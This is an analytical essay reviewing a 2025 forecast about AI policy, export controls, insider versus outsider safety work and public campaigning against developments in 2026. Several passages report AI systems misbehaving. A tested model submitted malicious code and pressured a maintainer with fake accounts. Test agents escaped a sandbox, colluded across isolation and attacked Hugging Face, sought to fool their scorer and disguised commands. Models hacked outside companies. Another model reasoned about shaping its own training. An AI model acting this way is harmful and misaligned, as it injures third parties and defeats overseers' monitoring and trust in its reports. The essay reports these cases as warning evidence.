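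That delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more than the delayed rules to someone worried about catastrophic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from these models' developers, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No federal official in Washington has these legal powers over the leading developers. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use them, especially against American companies that Trump has promised to defend.

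The commenter agreed with Lintz about Britain, whose influence comes largely from its relationship with the United States. The UK's main contribution has been its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and publishes research on their dangers. In one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

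Testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the institute shares the blame for what happened. But few other bodies outside the companies could have run the experiment, and it tested an American model. Such British work can influence American companies as long as they keep giving the institute access. Lintz's low rating fits British legislation better than it fits the institute.

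Klaassen and her co-authors think the new Congress could bring closer ties to Europe from 2027. Someone who left European policy work in January 2025 on Lintz's advice would have missed the start of enforcement, and might now also be missing early American interest in working with Europe.

### How much an American lead is worth

Lintz estimated that the American lead over China is only 3 to 12 months. If he is right, pausing for a year to fix a dangerous fault would use up the whole lead, whereas a country two years ahead could pause that long and still be in front. The theft of model weights could erase the lead even without a pause.

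Lintz did not know whether China would overtake an America that slowed down or keep following a little behind. He doubted anyone could ever settle the question well enough to convince decision-makers that slowing down was safe. If neither country can safely slow down alone, they have to do it together, which is why Lintz put more weight on an international agreement. He thought Trump might even be better placed than a Democrat to make a binding treaty with Beijing, just as people say only Richard Nixon, a famous anti-communist, could have gone to China.

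A commenter on the EA Forum disputed the first step of this argument, saying that chips don't spread as easily as methods. DeepSeek had needed tens of thousands of chips for its models, and the commenter expected some later stage to require hundreds of thousands or millions, which China would struggle to obtain under export controls. In that case, the controls could preserve an American lead even if every algorithm leaked. The commenter was less than 70% confident in part of this reasoning, and also questioned the assumption about theft, because governments have made private industries secure before.

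DeepSeek's efficiency was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that V3, the model underneath R1, had needed about a fifteenth of the computing power one would have expected based on GPT-4o, a model of similar quality. But V3 came later, and Amodei had said that developers generally get four times as much from the same computing power each year. By that reasoning, V3 was "somewhat 'on trend'", and other companies would have found most of its improvements anyway.

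Lintz partly agreed about chips. He thought China might already have enough for AGI but found it "far less clear" that it had enough for ASI, and he noted that the inference compute needed by models like o1 could make chip restrictions more effective after AGI. This also weakens his point about theft, because a country that steals a model's weights can run only as many copies as its chips allow. Export controls may therefore greatly limit what China can do with AGI, even if they do little to delay China's development of it.

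In December 2026 China's best open-weight models still trailed the strongest public American ones by some months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That lag is consistent with Lintz's estimate, and China has looked like a follower for the almost two years since he made it. The real gap could be wider, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

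These two years are a poor test of export controls, because the United States kept changing them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a new licensing rule for advanced American chips that covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they can't buy at home. It came amid an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia and Huang, by then its former chief executive. Bloomberg reports that the affair has emboldened members of Congress who want stricter controls.

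### An agreement built for Trump

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just called for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

The next day China's president, Xi Jinping, began a state visit to Washington. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their negotiators had held preparatory talks on AI alongside trade talks, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) records. The White House called the new dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology,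 while Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

This fits Lintz's advice that an agreement must be built with Trump in mind. Trump refused a multilateral framework, so an advocate who had spent 2025 designing a new UN body would have had nothing to offer him. He accepted a bilateral deal with China at a summit he hosted, alongside an extended trade truce and Chinese promises to buy American coal.

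The deal is a long way from a binding treaty. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such channels could keep problems from escalating. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned against regulation, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries have agreed to talk and to tell each other about accidents, but not to limit what their companies build. Lintz's argument requires such a limit if neither side can risk slowing down alone.

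## Should worried people join AI companies or press them from outside?

Lintz's second recommendation, to take a job at a leading AI company, is based on his forecast that companies will keep their best models to themselves for longer. If they do, only employees will be able to study those models, and outsiders will have "a tough time contributing meaningfully" to controlling them. Lintz also thought companies would matter more relative to governments if AGI came soon, so even a slightly more cautious culture among their staff could make a difference.

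Lintz was wary of organising inside companies, though, because the most conscientious employees might lose their influence. His plan therefore requires people to protect their influence now but be willing to use it up later, and his critics doubted that they would be willing.

### Whether insiders keep their aims

Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In the EA Forum comments, she saw "no meaningful path to impact on safety" for a researcher at an AI company. She expected non-disclosure agreements to silence employees, and feared "capture", in which someone who joins a company to change it gradually adopts its aims. She also wrote that so many effective altruists already worked at Anthropic that the movement had stopped scrutinising the company.

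Elmore had once studied a similar plan for helping wild animals, which was to place sympathetic people in agencies such as the US Fish and Wildlife Service to wait for a chance to nudge policy. After doing some interviews and looking at historical cases, she concluded that most of these people would absorb the agency's values before the chance came, and that even senior officials had little say over what their agency did. She guessed that at AI companies, one researcher in "generously, 10" would stay true to the original aim.

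The interviews are evidence only about government agencies, and Elmore granted that AI companies probably have more flexibility. The one-in-ten figure is only a guess. Another commenter countered with a guess that well over 10% of effective altruists who took well-paid finance jobs in order to donate had kept their values. The commenter had no data, and conceded that a bank's aims are merely unrelated to an altruist's, while an AI company's might be opposed to them. It is also easy to check a donor's loyalty every year from the size of the donations, but there is no similar test for a researcher who is waiting for a critical moment.

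Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Elmore that people somewhat overrate these jobs. But he pointed out that much of the good safety research happens inside the companies, and he thought it valuable for a company to have safety-minded staff when it builds a catastrophically dangerous AI. Readers can check the first claim against what the companies publish, but the second is a forecast, like Elmore's.

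Some commenters wanted insiders mainly as potential whistleblowers. One wrote that a single "brave or terrified person in the know" could reveal that a company was using something dangerous internally. Elmore agreed that this would be very useful but asked how a researcher's private knowledge would reach anyone who could act on it.

OpenAI's history gives both sides some support. Until 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The episode shows that a company can use employees' money to discourage them from speaking out. But Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, and people listened partly because of his years at OpenAI.

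In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (April 2025), Elmore told AI company employees to quit. She had favoured putting safety people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small enough for newcomers to shape its culture, but thought this had stopped working around the launch of ChatGPT. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that, in his experience, corruption was not inevitable, and that having worked at such a company gives people expertise and a better platform. He also thought that people who want jobs in AI policy face stronger pressure to keep quiet.

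Another reader, Jason, suggested that those who join anyway take precautions by living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company and announcing in advance what would make them leave. Jason also asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once. Elmore answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement would be clearer about the danger and more effective.

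Much of this disagreement depends on whether technical research can make advanced AI safe in time. One commenter in the original thread put the chance as low as 5% that existing ideas could protect people from superintelligence without a slowdown. On that view, a safety researcher inside a company achieves little even if they never change their mind. Someone more hopeful about the research has a reason to join one, accepting some risk of capture and taking Jason's precautions. The most useful evidence would be how often safety researchers at AI companies change their views, but nobody in either thread had data on this.

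People who do join also have to choose a company. Lintz thought that OpenAI's spending on data centres might give it a decisive advantage, and that people should be a little less confident in Anthropic as a true competitor. OpenAI has not gained that advantage, and Anthropic is at the front of the field. Anthropic had a strong lead in coding agents earlier in 2026, before OpenAI drew closer, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

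### How much outsiders can see

When Lintz wrote, there was little sign that companies were holding models back for longer. A LessWrong commenter thought the delay between training and release had been steady or shrinking. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, one seven months before his statement and one three months before, and he did not specify which he meant, so the delay was somewhere between two and nine months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about seven months after its main training run ended.

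The same commenter pointed out that a constant delay in releasing models leaves the public further behind when progress speeds up. In early 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months, so a model held back for seven months had about twice the time horizon of the best public model. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, the same delay would make the difference almost fourfold.

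Shlegeris thought the previous year was evidence against Lintz's argument. Open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed ones, and outside researchers now seemed mostly better placed to do research than those inside. Lintz conceded that open models helped and that the companies' secret models might not be fundamentally different. But he expected companies to lock everything down as they approached AGI and wanted people inside by then.

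By 2026 the best models were sometimes unavailable, though not always for the reasons Lintz gave, profit and secrecy. That summer the US government was responsible for much of the restriction. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and limit access to it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The companies had good reason to resist. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers earn their money in the few months after a release, before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive.

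The companies did keep some models to themselves. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally and covered in its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic judged it only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so the hidden lead was small at that point.

Open-weight models have allowed people outside AI companies to keep doing safety research, as Shlegeris expected. For example, the safety organisation Apollo Research studied GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Apollo reported that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its conduct during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

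An outsider could therefore research an important AI safety problem without joining a company. But such models are available only if their developers choose to release them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights at launch because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Outsiders can't learn what an American company is doing with its own systems by studying open models. They need the company to give them access, and METR has obtained more of it than anyone else. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

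METR's October review shows what outsiders miss without such access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The report covers misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

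Anthropic had the right to veto that review but did not use it. Six METR staff have since received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their published analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with this greater access, again found the risk from the July models low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

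A few outsiders can therefore learn a great deal without becoming employees, an option Lintz did not consider. They may still be captured by the companies, however. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes and some METR staff have close friends at AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits before anyone has settled how to measure the risk. Everyone else must trust the judgement of the few who have seen the evidence.

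### Warning shots from the test lab

Lintz expected warning shots to become "somewhat less likely" because AI companies might never release their most advanced models. Several warning shots occurred in the summer of 2026, and some came from unreleased models.

In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to cheat on the test but believed the automated scorer would catch them, so most of the attackers were looking for information to help them fool it. In about 7% of the records, an agent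 had pretended to run one command while running another.

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype for internal use that OpenAI never intended to release. Companies give their internal agents powerful tools, and these agents got onto the internet on their own. Lintz had assumed that if a model was kept inside a company, any failure would happen there too.

Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic described four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online, and they broke into outside companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express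 in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Lintz's worry about secrecy is still partly justified. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, Nolan writes. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about it. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after it noticed while preparing material for METR that its first search had missed some records. The outside investigators of the OpenAI attack had six days on the premises. OpenAI did not let them examine events after 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

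These failures did prompt people to act. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is not sure there will be another warning as clear, since later agents could hide their actions better.

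### Campaigning in public

Lintz put communications first among his recommendations and thought the field lacked popular stories of AI doom. He credited two books, *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, with doing "a reasonable job back in 2013", though Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017. He also overlooked the 2023 *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Joe Biden watched it that year, and an aide told the Associated Press that it had given him more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. He was already concerned, so the film may have changed little, but the episode lends some support to Lintz's idea that a good film could matter.

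Several such stories followed his essay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in September 2025. JD Vance, the vice-president and a member of the "right-leaning elite" Lintz had in mind, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. These works reached the audiences Lintz had in mind, but there is no good evidence of how many minds they changed.

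Campaigners also tried petitions and protests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked people to support a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, from both the American left and right. The protests of 2025 were much smaller. An organiser recruiting for a Paris demonstration in the comments on Lintz's essay described the group as "a handful of people". That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

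The appeal that drew the most notice came from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

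This is the best evidence so far on Lintz's question about organising inside companies. Senior people put their names to a public appeal and kept their jobs, and employees of rival companies acted together. But they did not have to defy their employers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI had called in June for the ability to slow development, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* says both companies endorsed the employees' statement. The statement therefore doesn't show whether employees would oppose their company when it wanted to go faster, which is the situation Elmore worries about. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names even though their companies supported the statement.

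The employees were also careful not to ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many of the industry's leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but none of them can risk going first. Better-intentioned staff inside one company, such as Anthropic, can't solve that problem. It takes action by a government or an agreement between governments, which outside pressure could bring about.

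The public would probably support some of that pressure. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found in the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Respondents commit to nothing by giving such answers, which don't show that people would change their vote over AI or that they are thinking about extinction.

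On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on a related issue, data centres, in 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

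Lintz asked what general idea the public could support that would also reduce the risk from AI. Opposition to data centres is popular, and enough of it could slow the growth of computing power. But a company that loses a vote can build in another town, or try again with promises of cheaper electricity and cleaner generators. Safety campaigners who join these fights will find allies who win elections, but they will still have to persuade those allies to care about what the companies do with the data centres they already have.
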